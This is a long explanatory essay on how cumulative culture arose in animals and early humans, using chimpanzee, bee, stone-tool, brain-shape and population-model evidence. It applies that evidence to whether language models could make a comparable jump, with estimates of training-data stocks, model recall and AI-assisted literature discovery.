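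Children also copy useless steps that chimpanzees skip. If a demonstrator taps a box for no reason before raking out the reward, for example, children tap it too. Copying every step is the safe choice with a recipe like the one for bitter manioc, even though it looks foolish in a laboratory. Laland and Seed suggest that blind copying benefits a species whose tools and recipes work for hidden reasons.

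Experiments with adults support the idea that culture can improve without much understanding. Researchers pass a task such as building a paper aeroplane along a chain of people, each of whom learns from those before. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports that the results can improve even when nobody correctly understands why. People only have to copy the versions that work best. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* reports that when baboons were tested with the same method, their behaviour became more structured as it passed from one to the next. So some of the order in human culture may come from transmission itself. Still, the people in these chains already had modern human brains, and the experimenters usually decided what counted as success.

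### Learning what nobody in the group could invent

Two experiments published in March 2024 challenged the view that apes never copy a technique they couldn't have invented themselves. Sceptics could long use this view to explain away most ape traditions. If a captive ape that has never seen nut cracking works out how to do it, wild apes may also reinvent it one by one, perhaps after others have drawn their attention to the nuts and stones.

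The first took place at a sanctuary in Zambia, where 66 chimpanzees live in two groups. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) describe a box that worked like a vending machine. To get a few peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open, drop the ball into a hole in the drawer and push the drawer back in.

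1. The researchers left a working box in each enclosure for three months, with about 75 balls lying around it. Many chimpanzees tried, but none solved it.
2. They trained one adult female from each group in private, for about 20 minutes a day over eight days.
3. They then gave each group 39 two-hour sessions in which the others could watch her.

Fourteen of the other 64 chimpanzees learned the skill, each after seeing at least nine successful attempts. A female called Rachel learned after seeing nine and went on to operate the box 926 times. Another female, Renate, saw 406 successful attempts but never learned.

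The researchers compared the order in which the chimpanzees learned with the record of who had watched whom. They estimate that between 18.5% and 100% of the learning events came from social transmission, so watching very probably mattered, but the study can't show how much. The study has other weaknesses. The researchers lost most of the video from the first three months in a theft. For the demonstrations, they moved the box to the mesh beside the indoor quarters, where a person handed over the food. They leave open whether the chimpanzees copied the technique itself or learned only which objects mattered and where.

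*Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* describes a smaller experiment at the same sanctuary, in which four chimpanzees failed to learn stone toolmaking through any of six kinds of social learning. Four animals are too few to show what the species can do, but the failure suggests that chimpanzees' ability to copy a sequence of simple actions doesn't extend to every skill.

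Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, tested animals with far smaller brains. To reach sugar solution under the clear lid of a box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which earned no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day without a demonstrator, two for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened a box. The researchers could train demonstrators only by putting extra sugar under the blue tab and later taking it away. They then paired trained bees with 15 untrained ones, five of which learned to open the box without ever receiving a reward for pushing the blue tab.

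The five bees that learned may not have copied the technique, strictly speaking. Some demonstrators pushed the tabs separately, and none of the five bees paired with them learned. The others squeezed between the tabs in one movement, and five of their ten partners learned. A bee that followed close behind a squeezing demonstrator would have made almost the same movement itself. Bridges and colleagues also concede that one bee in a million might solve the box alone. But bumblebees forage for only about eight days on average, so the control colonies had more time than most bees get.

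### What the 2024 results changed

Before 2024, researchers already had some evidence that animals can improve on what they learn from one another. Bridges and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of homing pigeons found better routes faster when researchers kept replacing one member of each pair. A lone pigeon could in theory have found the same route, whereas the chimpanzees and bees learned something that none of them had managed to work out alone.

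Simple cumulative culture therefore no longer looks uniquely human, although neither 2024 experiment required the chimpanzees or bees to improve on what they had learned, or showed them doing so. People supplied the original solution to both boxes. Whether other species have the full combination is still debated, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

The results pose a problem for the no-waste argument. The number of skilled chimpanzees grew from the two that were trained to 16 in two months, so the skill was spreading rather than dying out. If chimpanzees can keep a technique that they failed to invent in three months, they may mainly lack further improvements to learn. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also think social transmission itself is unlikely to be what limits animal culture. In the retention model, this would make *g*, the new knowledge that people get out of old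 knowledge, more important than *f*, the fraction they keep. Pope can reply that two months is much shorter than a generation, and that a group may copy one trick well and still lose most of what its members know. The experiments don't test that, but they do show that the ability to learn more than one could invent isn't enough to cause a human-style jump.

### Open-endedness

If animals can accumulate culture, something else must explain why human culture went so much further, a question that *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* raised in 2022. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Morgan and Feldman compared human culture with animal cultures and with other ways parents affect their offspring without changing their genes. They concluded that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. They propose that human culture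 is special because it is open-ended, with no fixed limit to what it can come to include.

*What makes human culture unique?* (ASU News, 2024) reports that humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex over time. This added complexity stays within song, whereas people who began by improving stone tools eventually developed metallurgy, law and algebra.

Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, offers one way to explain this. He distinguishes improving techniques that rely on natural effects people already use from discovering new effects to use. Bowmakers, for example, can improve a bow's wood, string and shape, but these changes all rely on the springiness of bent materials, and eventually there is little left to gain. Gunpowder uses a chemical reaction instead, which opens up a new series of improvements. Derex argues that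 human culture is open-ended because people keep finding new effects to use.

Open-endedness fits Pope's answer to Kulveit, in which animal traditions stay at a fixed level while human culture keeps growing, but it doesn't settle what causes the difference. Language alone could explain it, because language can carry knowledge about anything people can put into words. In that case the jump came from a better way to pass on knowledge, which language models have received along with the text. But finding new effects to exploit may also require a mind that looks for hidden causes, as preschoolers seem to do with the trap. If so, a model could absorb everything people have discovered and still be poor at opening up new fields.

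### More information capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that the decisive change was an increase in the brain's information capacity, meaning how much information it can store and how much it can pass between its parts in a given time. They reject the idea that evolution added a special device for language, social reasoning or tools.

A larger capacity can produce abilities that look new. To notice the repetition in the sequence ABAB, a learner has to hold four items in mind. Someone who can hold only three never sees the pattern, however many examples they get. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this with a computer model that searches for a rule shorter than the sequence it describes. Even an ideal learner with room for fewer than four or five items would find almost no such rules and could only memorize. Analogies also require holding four items in mind, since "dog is to wolf as cat is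 to cougar" relates two pairs.

Experiments have compared how fast different species learn. In one task, the subject sees three objects and gets a reward for choosing the odd one out.

| Group | Average trials needed to reach 90% correct |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Children aged 3 to 5 | 203 |
| Children aged 6 | 96 |

Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials. A special talent for social life does not easily explain such a large gap between children and these animals on a task with arbitrary objects. But part of the gap may still come from culture, because children grow up with games and instructions. Cantlon and Piantadosi themselves attribute some of it to teaching.

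A better test gives an ape and a child similar experience. One project compared a bonobo and a child, both two years old, who had learned from infancy to use a keyboard of symbols and to understand speech. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than it produced. It could distinguish a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water, but it had trouble with a request to hand over two things at once. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute this trouble to a limit on how many things it could keep in mind.

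Similar input gave very different results here, which is evidence against the simplest version of "just more data transmitted", although one child and one bonobo are a tiny sample. Laland and Seed find the same pattern more widely. Apes raised by people do better than other apes but remain clearly different from humans, which Laland and Seed take as strong evidence for biological differences. Pope's account is consistent with this, because he never claimed that an ape's brain would be enough.

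The evidence for a general difference in capacity is weaker than the table suggests. After a year of practice, chimpanzees could recall the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people, but with six numerals they got 65% correct and people got 80%. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly, and that researchers still have to test whether capacity causes the differences. Three years earlier, Laland and Seed reviewed much of the same field and found little evidence that humans are vastly better at general-purpose thinking, though they considered it possible.

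If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, the human jump required only a larger version of the same kind of mind, not a new kind. In that case, AI developers have already been repeating the important change for years by making models larger, which makes it less likely that AI lacks some special human ingredient. A jump is still possible, since a learner that can hold four items in mind instead of three can suddenly see patterns it couldn't see before. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that artificial neural networks improve smoothly with size on some tasks and abruptly on others.

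### Why living species cannot show which came first

Laland and Seed reviewed memory and planning, tool use, problem solving, social understanding, communication and general-purpose thinking. They found no single trait that is unique to humans and explains human success by itself. They think abilities strengthen one another. For example, language helps a child learn about tools, and understanding other people's intentions helps with language. The same happened over evolutionary time. Ancestors who learned well from others could get richer food, which could support larger brains, and larger brains made it possible to learn still more.

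A loop of this kind could have started with better brains that made culture possible, or with culture that favoured people whose brains could use it. Either way, today's humans would have large brains and rich culture, and chimpanzees would have less of both, so comparing the two species can't show which came first. Even Cantlon and Piantadosi, who stress the brain, suggest that its capacity may have grown in response to the demands of an increasingly rich culture.

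Chimpanzees can't stand in for the starting point either, because their ancestors and ours separated some six million years ago and both lines have evolved since. As *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* points out, the differences we see now did not exist at the split, and the advantages they bring today don't explain why they first evolved. The species that would fill the gap, such as Neanderthals, are extinct, so researchers can't test them. It would also be unethical to raise a child without culture to see what a human brain does alone. To put the changes in order, researchers need dated evidence from stone tools, fossil skulls and ancient genes.

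## The human jump: what tools, skulls and population size show

If human brains reached their modern form long before technology began to advance quickly, culture probably drove that advance. If brains and technology changed together, better brains remain a possible cause.

The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi in Kenya and are about 3.3 million years old. Their makers struck sharp flakes off a lump of stone called a core. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Alastair Key, 2026) dates the first shaped hand-axes to about 1.75 million years ago, fire use to at least 780,000 years ago and wooden spears to at least 400,000 years ago. For most of this time, the toolmakers were hominins other than *Homo sapiens*. Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line.

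### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for when tools became too complicated to make without cumulative culture. They counted the steps in each of 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology*.

No one can observe early hominins working without culture, so Paige and Perreault took their baselines from the tools of living primates such as chimpanzees, the work of people with no experience of shaping stone, and experiments in which flakes were struck at random. These baselines ranged from one to six steps.

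| Period | Steps in the toolmaking sequences |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

*ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (ASU News, 2024) reports a study's conclusion that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. Hearths and stone blades fixed to handles also appear in this broad period, according to the article. The date may be earlier than the split between Neanderthals and modern humans, in which case both inherited the ability.

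The date depends on how complex a tool must be to count as evidence of cumulative culture. In his doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige (2022) compared nearly 1,200 collections of tools and put reliance on cumulative culture at about 2 million years ago, when some tools first went beyond what random flaking was likely to produce. The baseline may also be too high, because its upper end matches the brush-tipped sticks that some chimpanzees use to fish for termites. These sticks take up to six steps to make, and Paige regards them as a possible case of cumulative culture. Stone tools also reflect only part of what hominins knew, since a group could have handed down elaborate knowledge of plants and left no trace of it. So the evidence that cumulative culture was under way by 600,000 years ago is stronger than the evidence that it began then.

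An unbroken series of tools doesn't prove unbroken teaching either. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that hominins ever forgot how to make stone tools. But if individuals could work out the first techniques for themselves, as *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* argues, tools would keep appearing in the record even if groups often lost the skill.

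The early date is hard to reconcile with a simple account of accumulation. Six hundred thousand years is about 30,000 generations of 20 years, long enough for the growing population in the retention model to double its stock almost 800 times. Actual growth was far smaller. For most of that time, hominin groups must have been below the threshold for lasting growth or barely above it, and something else had to change before culture could grow rapidly.

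Larger brains are one possible explanation for the rise in tool complexity. Brains grew from about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, an early hominin, to between 1,350 and 1,500 in modern humans and Neanderthals. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* notes that over the last 500,000 years this growth was largely independent of body size. Brain size and tool complexity rose over overlapping periods, so the dates alone cannot separate them. But brain size is an unreliable guide to ability. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on an Indonesian island until some 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres.

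### The disputed revolution

The archaeologist Richard Klein (1995) proposed a much later and more sudden change. He argued that people began to behave in fully modern ways only between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, after a change in how the brain was organized. If he is right, the human jump began with a better brain, and the no-waste argument is wrong about what caused it.

Klein acknowledged that his proposed change would be almost invisible in fossils, because skulls preserve the size of a brain but provide "little or no secure evidence for brain structure". He also acknowledged evidence that some Africans behaved in modern ways more than 90,000 years ago and that some Neanderthals did too.

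Later finds have made these difficulties worse. McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued that modern behaviour developed gradually in Africa, and *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort* dates the start of the build-up they describe to between 200,000 and 150,000 years ago. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* lists some of the African evidence, including mixed pigments and pierced shells from around 100,000 years ago and engraved plaques at Blombos Cave in South Africa by about 80,000 years ago. Meanwhile, Neanderthals were wearing the talons of birds of prey and burying their dead, according to *Organization of residential space, site function variability, and seasonality of activities*. A mutation 50,000 years ago cannot explain habits that began tens of thousands of years earlier, some of them among Neanderthals.

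Both sides have to infer how people thought from the objects that happened to survive. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, discuss work by Stibbard-Hawkes on present-day African foragers, who are as modern as anyone but may leave very few lasting signs of symbolic behaviour. The absence of beads at an old site is therefore weak evidence that the people who lived there lacked such behaviour. But Colagè and d'Errico also cite a test of whether the increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago, about Klein's date, is an illusion caused by older objects decaying. The test found that the increase was real, though it may not have been the beginning of modern behaviour.

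Language could have changed gradually too. Colagè and d'Errico assessed what kind of learning each of 103 Stone Age skills and customs would need to survive from one generation to the next. They conclude that people could explain things to one another, perhaps with a mixture of gesture and speech, by at least 600,000 years ago, and that the crucial period for modern language was between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. They concede that archaeologists judge how hard these skills were without having grown up with them.

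### Rounder brains and candidate genes

Since Klein wrote, researchers have found a way to get some information about brain organization from skulls. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, scanned 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls and reconstructed the space inside each braincase. The oldest skulls, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old and held brains of around 1,400 millilitres, which is within today's range. But those brains were long and low, like those of Neanderthals, whereas people today have rounder brains.

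The human skull became rounder gradually. Only skulls less than 35,000 years old have fully modern shapes, and Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* places the final changes between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Two brain regions bulged outward: the parietal lobes, which contribute to planning and memory, and the cerebellum, which contributes to movement and language. Babies today develop the round shape within a few months around birth, while the brain is forming its connections, so the researchers suspect that early brain development changed. Hublin observes that the slow change in shape seems to parallel the spread of modern behaviour, which was also slow.

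People had modern-sized brains some 200,000 years before the engraved plaques and pierced shells, which favours a cultural explanation. But brain shape changed while those objects were becoming common, so cognitive change remains a possible explanation. The evidence from shape is limited, because a cast of the inside of a skull records only the brain's outer surface, and no one knows how much the rounding affected thought.

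Candidate genes for the human jump have not held up well. In 2002, Stanford Magazine's *RED ALL OVER* presented research on a gene related to language as support for Klein. Geneticists later found the supposedly modern variant of that gene, FOXP2, in Neanderthal DNA, according to American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins*.

A newer candidate, TKTL1, met a similar objection. Pinson and colleagues (2022) reported that the modern version, which differs from the Neanderthal one by a single building block in the protein, leads to more neurons in the developing cortex. Herai and colleagues (2023) answered that some people alive today carry the "Neanderthal" version. Tajima and colleagues (2025) gave mice the modern human version of a third gene, NOVA1, and the animals' calls changed, but that is weak evidence about the origin of speech. Any of these genes may have mattered a little,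 but none provides the single genetic change that Klein's argument needed.

### How a small population can lose skills

The delay might also have a cause outside the brain. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that a population can be too small to keep its hardest skills. In his model, everyone in a generation of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the last generation. Most fall short, but a few get lucky or think of an improvement, and the best of them becomes the model for the next generation. The expected change in the top level of skill is

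−*α* + *β* × (ln *N* + 0.577).

Here *α* is how far the most likely copy falls short, so it is larger for harder skills, and *β* is how much the copies vary. A larger *N* helps because the best of many attempts tends to be better than the best of a few. Setting the change to zero gives the smallest population that can keep a skill:

*N* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

| Difficulty of the skill (*α*/*β*) | Learners needed to keep it |
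|---|---|
| 5 | about 80 |
| 7 | about 620 |
| 8 | about 1,700 |
| 9 | about 4,600 |

For each extra unit of difficulty, a skill needs a population 2.7 times as large to maintain it. A shrinking population would keep its simple skills but gradually lose its most complicated ones, even though its members were as intelligent as before.

Henrich's example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at least 10,000 years ago, leaving a population of perhaps 4,000. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a much smaller toolkit than mainland Aboriginal people. They had no bone tools and ate no scaled fish, though their ancestors had left bone points and fish bones in older deposits. Henrich argues that isolation left too few learners to maintain the difficult crafts.

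Critics doubt that the Tasmanians lost anything by accident. They may have stopped fishing because they had plenty of seals and shellfish. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argued that the model links population to culture only under implausible conditions. If children learn mainly from their parents, for example, the number of other experts on the island makes little difference. They also argued that the model's predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence, including studies in which the size of foragers' toolkits depended more on environmental risk than on population.

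Henrich and several co-authors replied that the effect doesn't require everyone to copy the best person, and that it depends on how many people are in contact, not the size of one camp. Some of the evidence in Paige's thesis supports them. Villagers in rural Fiji tend to learn the most difficult skills later in life, from older specialists, and modern foragers spend much of their time with people they are not related to. Still, this defence makes the theory harder to test on the distant past, because archaeologists can roughly estimate how many people lived in a region but not how many of them met.

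The result also depends on what counts as complex. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* defines complexity by how much the parts of a skill depend on one another. For example, later hand-axe makers prepared the edge of the core before striking it. The blow now worked only if the preparation was good, which raised the number of nested levels in the task from four to six. With this definition, population size has a much smaller effect in the models.

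Climate is another rival explanation. Ziegler, Simon and colleagues (2013), in *Development of Middle Stone Age innovation linked to rapid climate change*, found that bursts of innovation in South Africa coincided with abrupt shifts to a wetter climate. But wetter land can feed more people, so population size could still explain the innovation. The model is most useful for showing that the fraction *f* of knowledge that a group retains need not be a fixed property of its members' brains. It remains unproven as an explanation of any particular case, including Tasmania.

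### Brains and culture in a loop

Brains, population and culture may each have changed the others, as in the loop that Laland and Seed describe. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2018) call their version of it the cultural brain hypothesis and test it with a computer simulation. Its imaginary individuals repeat a simple life cycle:

1. They are born with a brain of some size and a tendency to learn either alone or from others.
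2. They acquire useful knowledge, up to the limit of what their brains can hold.
3. Some move to other groups.
4. Those with more knowledge are more likely to survive and reproduce, while larger brains carry a cost because they need more food.

A bigger brain is worth the extra food it needs only if there is enough useful knowledge to learn. As others accumulate knowledge, bigger brains become more useful, and more learners with bigger brains can keep a larger stock of it. In parts of the simulation, this feedback keeps reinforcing itself until groups know far more than their members could discover alone. This happens only in a narrow set of conditions. Copying has to be accurate, and knowledge has to bring in enough food to support the extra brain tissue. These requirements would help to explain why so few species have taken this path. A simulation can show that such a loop is possible,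 but not that it produced humans.

Key describes several cases where the fossils are consistent with a feedback loop but don't show which change came first. A hominin hand bone from 1.42 million years ago has a small projection that steadies the middle of the hand when it grips a heavy tool. Hand-axes may have become practical only once hominins had this projection, or generations of heavy tool use may have favoured those who had it. The same problem affects the loop between diet and brains, in which richer food allowed a smaller gut, leaving more energy for the brain. Key calls this "circular causality" and thinks only much more detailed evidence could resolve it.

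A feedback loop between brains and culture weakens any single-cause explanation, including Klein's and Pope's. If better brains made culture more valuable and culture made better brains more valuable, it makes little sense to ask which of them produced the jump. Pope can accept this, since he needs only one necessary ingredient that AI training doesn't share. But he treats brain growth as a smooth background process to which culture was then added. In a loop, culture caused part of that growth, and retention (*f*) and inventiveness (*g*) rose together. The early record therefore can't establish that better transmission alone made the difference.

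### The last 10,000 years

The most recent part of human history fits Pope's premise much better. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago and writing a little over 5,000 years ago, and nearly everything people think of as civilization followed. Brains had reached their modern shape well before that, and if anything they then got slightly smaller. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* cites data that put the decrease within the last 10,000 years.

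Human genes kept changing, but the best-known genetic changes followed changes in culture. Herding peoples evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. In West Africa, farmers cleared forest, which gave mosquitoes more places to breed, and a gene variant that protects against malaria then became more common. Neither genetic change improved people's technical ability. *The Cultural Contribution to Evolvability* (Lala and O'Brien, 2023) describes genetic change as increasingly peripheral to how humans adapt.

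Geography makes a late mutation even less likely as the cause. The ancestors of Native Americans had separated from the peoples of western Asia well before anyone farmed, yet both groups independently developed agriculture, cities and writing. A new gene would have had to arise on both sides of the ocean. A much simpler explanation is that people everywhere already had the necessary brains, and the warmer, steadier climate after the last ice age made farming worthwhile. Farming then supported larger populations, and cities brought more people into contact.

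This is good evidence for Pope's claim that capabilities can grow enormously while brains stay much the same. It is weaker evidence about what started the growth. People had been passing on complicated skills for more than half a million years before farming began, so farming did not mark the point when knowledge first outlived the people who learned it. Writing certainly raised the share of knowledge that survived. But denser populations, specialists and trade also helped people get more new ideas from what they already knew, and no one has measured how much of the growth came from each.

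## How much of the written record models have taken in

A premise of the catch-up argument is that language models have already absorbed most of what people have written down. On the threshold view, models have been trained on this material but have barely begun to use it.

An old medical paper shows why both could be partly right. The paper may exist only on a library shelf, and no developer has collected it. If it is online, a developer may have trained a model on it, but the model may still be unable to recall its findings. A model that can recall the findings may never connect them with a second paper that explains them.

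### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They worked it out as follows:

1. They used Google's index as a stand-in for the searchable web and estimated that it contains 250 billion pages.
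2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each figure gave a median of 510 trillion.
3. They judged from filtering experiments that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance.
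4. Developers can train on good text more than once, so they multiplied the result by a factor of up to five.

For example, keeping 20% of 510 trillion tokens and counting them three times gives 306 trillion. But a second pass over a book only gives the model another chance to learn from it. Without the repeats, the estimate implies about 50 to 200 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text.

Villalobos and colleagues expected a single training run to use the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Their first forecast, from 2022, was that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They changed it because carefully filtered web pages proved at least as useful as collections of books and papers, and training repeatedly on the same text worked well. These findings raised their estimate of the stock at least tenfold, so another improvement in filtering could move the date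 again. In its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI kept the same range for the stock and still thought the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030.

### How much developers have used

OpenAI and Google did not disclose how much text they used to train GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, respectively, but some other developers publish their figures. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens of text and other media, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, which collects developers' own statements, lists 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a collection of more than 32 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek's larger model made roughly one pass through it during training. Someone reading English for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need more than half a million years to read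 that much text.

Epoch's estimate implies that the web holds 50 to 200 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text. DeepSeek's collection is 16% to 64% as large, but it covers a smaller share of that text because it also includes material from outside the public web. Developers who publish their figures have therefore used a substantial part of the good public text, but probably not all of it.

Training sets also seem to have stopped growing quickly. Epoch AI found that those for leading language models had grown by a factor of 2.7 a year, and its *dataset size trend* gives a factor of 3.7. Even at the lower rate, a training set of 40 trillion tokens in 2025 would have grown to more than 100 trillion in 2026. But DeepSeek used 33 trillion, and the newsletter *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* gives 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, another leading Chinese model. Companies that keep their figures secret may have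 used far more.

Ilya Sutskever predicted a change of this kind at a conference in Vancouver in December 2024. He said "We have but one internet" and compared training data to fossil fuel, according to Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*. The Chinese developer Moonshot mentioned the increasingly limited supply of high-quality human data in its report *Kimi K2* (2025).

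Since then, developers have kept improving models by relying more on other kinds of training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek used only tens of millions of tokens of human-written material, mostly problems with checkable answers, to train its R1 model to reason. The model's attempts at those problems came to trillions of tokens. Progress therefore continued despite the slower growth in text, though a simple version of the catch-up argument might have suggested it would stop.

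### What developers could still add

Training a model on the same text repeatedly helps only up to a point. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text, but the gains shrank rapidly after that. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports experiments that trained small models, with 300 million weights, on a fixed collection of 200 million tokens. Too many passes made the models worse at predicting new text, and using ten times as many weights reduced the error by less than 0.1. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) also finds that a fixed collection limits how large a model can usefully be and how many passes are useful.

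Filtering improves the average quality of the text. DeepSeek, for example, removed web pages generated automatically or from templates. But developers choose filters mainly for their effect on overall performance, so a filter could discard a badly written page that has the only surviving account of something.

Private text is plentiful but mostly less useful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens. They calculate that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and doing so would seriously violate privacy. Token counts are also a poor measure of knowledge. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million different books. At 100,000 tokens each, they would total 13 trillion tokens, about 1% of the text in messaging apps, yet they surely contain far more knowledge. Company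 records and laboratory notebooks could also be valuable, because much of what they contain never reaches the web.

Other languages add little text overall, though some of it may record things that nobody has written about in English. *Arkios* (2026), which describes a small English and Nepali model, reports finding only 4.18 billion unique tokens of public Nepali text, less than a seven-thousandth of DeepSeek's collection. It predicts that a larger model trained on the same text would improve much more in English than in Nepali.

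Estimates for video vary more widely. Villalobos and colleagues counted each image or second of video as 30 tokens, which put the world's public images and video at about 1,650 trillion tokens. They concluded that this wouldn't prevent a shortage. Epoch AI later suggested that images, video and audio might make the stock of public data at least ten times larger, but acknowledged that there is no clear way to compare them with text. Moonshot has already trained a later version of Kimi on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed images and text, according to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*. Video may be most useful for learning skills that people never wrote down.

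### Reading compared with remembering

DeepSeek trained its two V4 models on almost the same amount of text, but the larger one, Pro, has more than five times as many weights as the smaller one, Flash. The company tested both before any further training.

| | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Weights | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 30.1% | 55.2% |
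| Factual questions (FACTS Parametric) | 33.9% | 62.6% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 86.9% | 87.5% |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 57.4% | 64.5% |

Pro recalled nearly twice as many facts as Flash but was trained on only about 3% more text, so the amount of text was not the main limit on Flash's recall. Even Pro missed almost half the questions in the first test, whose short answers are generally available on the web. Factors other than size also affect recall, since DeepSeek's previous model scored slightly lower than Flash on that test despite having more than twice as many weights. Better text and training methods can help a model retain more.

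Connecting facts is harder still. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, and it was right 79% of the time. When given the parent's name and asked for the famous child, it was right only 33% of the time. The model had learned the connection in one direction but could not reliably use it in the other.

More repetition may not solve this problem. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), researchers trained small models on the same text about 100 to 650 times, until the models had memorized it completely. The models' ability to combine facts was still limited by what they had been exposed to in training.

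Neither result shows what a current model can do with a search engine and time to reason. GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact when it was stated in the context window. A model that retrieves two documents and compares them doesn't need to have both in its weights, but it still has to search for the right two.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, pointed out that two published findings can imply a third that nobody has noticed, because different specialists read each one. He called such unnoticed findings "undiscovered public knowledge".

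His best-known example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold or stress cuts off blood flow to the fingers and toes. One group of papers reported that patients' blood tended to be unusually thick and that their platelets, the cells that form clots, stuck together too easily. Another group reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two groups rarely cited each other, and nobody had published the obvious suggestion that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A small clinical trial in 1989 found that it helped patients who had the condition on its own, but not those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease.

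Every fact Swanson used was already in a library. The difficulty was choosing which facts to put together. A million papers can form about 500 billion pairs, almost all of them useless. Reading everything makes every pair available, but picking out the ones that matter takes the kind of judgement that Byrnes calls discernment.

AI models have recently become useful for finding forgotten results. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the unsolved ones. Bloom replied that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which was useful to Bloom, but readers of the announcement had thought it solved them itself.

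A more systematic search followed in January 2026. For *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng and colleagues ran a Google model on 700 problems that the website listed as open and had experts check the promising answers. They resolved 13, eight by finding solutions already in the literature and five with proofs that seemed new. They concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult. They also warned that a model can reproduce a proof from its training text without anyone recognizing the source, so some apparently new proofs may turn out to be old.

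These cases are easier than Swanson's because someone had already stated the question and one paper contained the answer. Swanson had to think of the question and combine two sets of papers. A closer parallel is Robin, a system of AI agents that the nonprofit FutureHouse described in 2025. The agents searched the medical literature and suggested that ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, might treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People then tested the drug on cultured retinal cells, with encouraging results. This shows that a model can propose a plausible link between separate areas of research, though tests on cells can't establish that the drug helps patients.

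### The thinking that authors leave out

Even a model that could connect everything in print would miss much of how people reached their conclusions. In a 1963 talk, the biologist Peter Medawar asked whether the scientific paper was a fraud. He meant that papers, even when their results are genuine, present research as an orderly progress from observations to conclusions and leave out the guesses and false starts. A model trained to predict such papers therefore gets much less practice at finding results than at presenting them.

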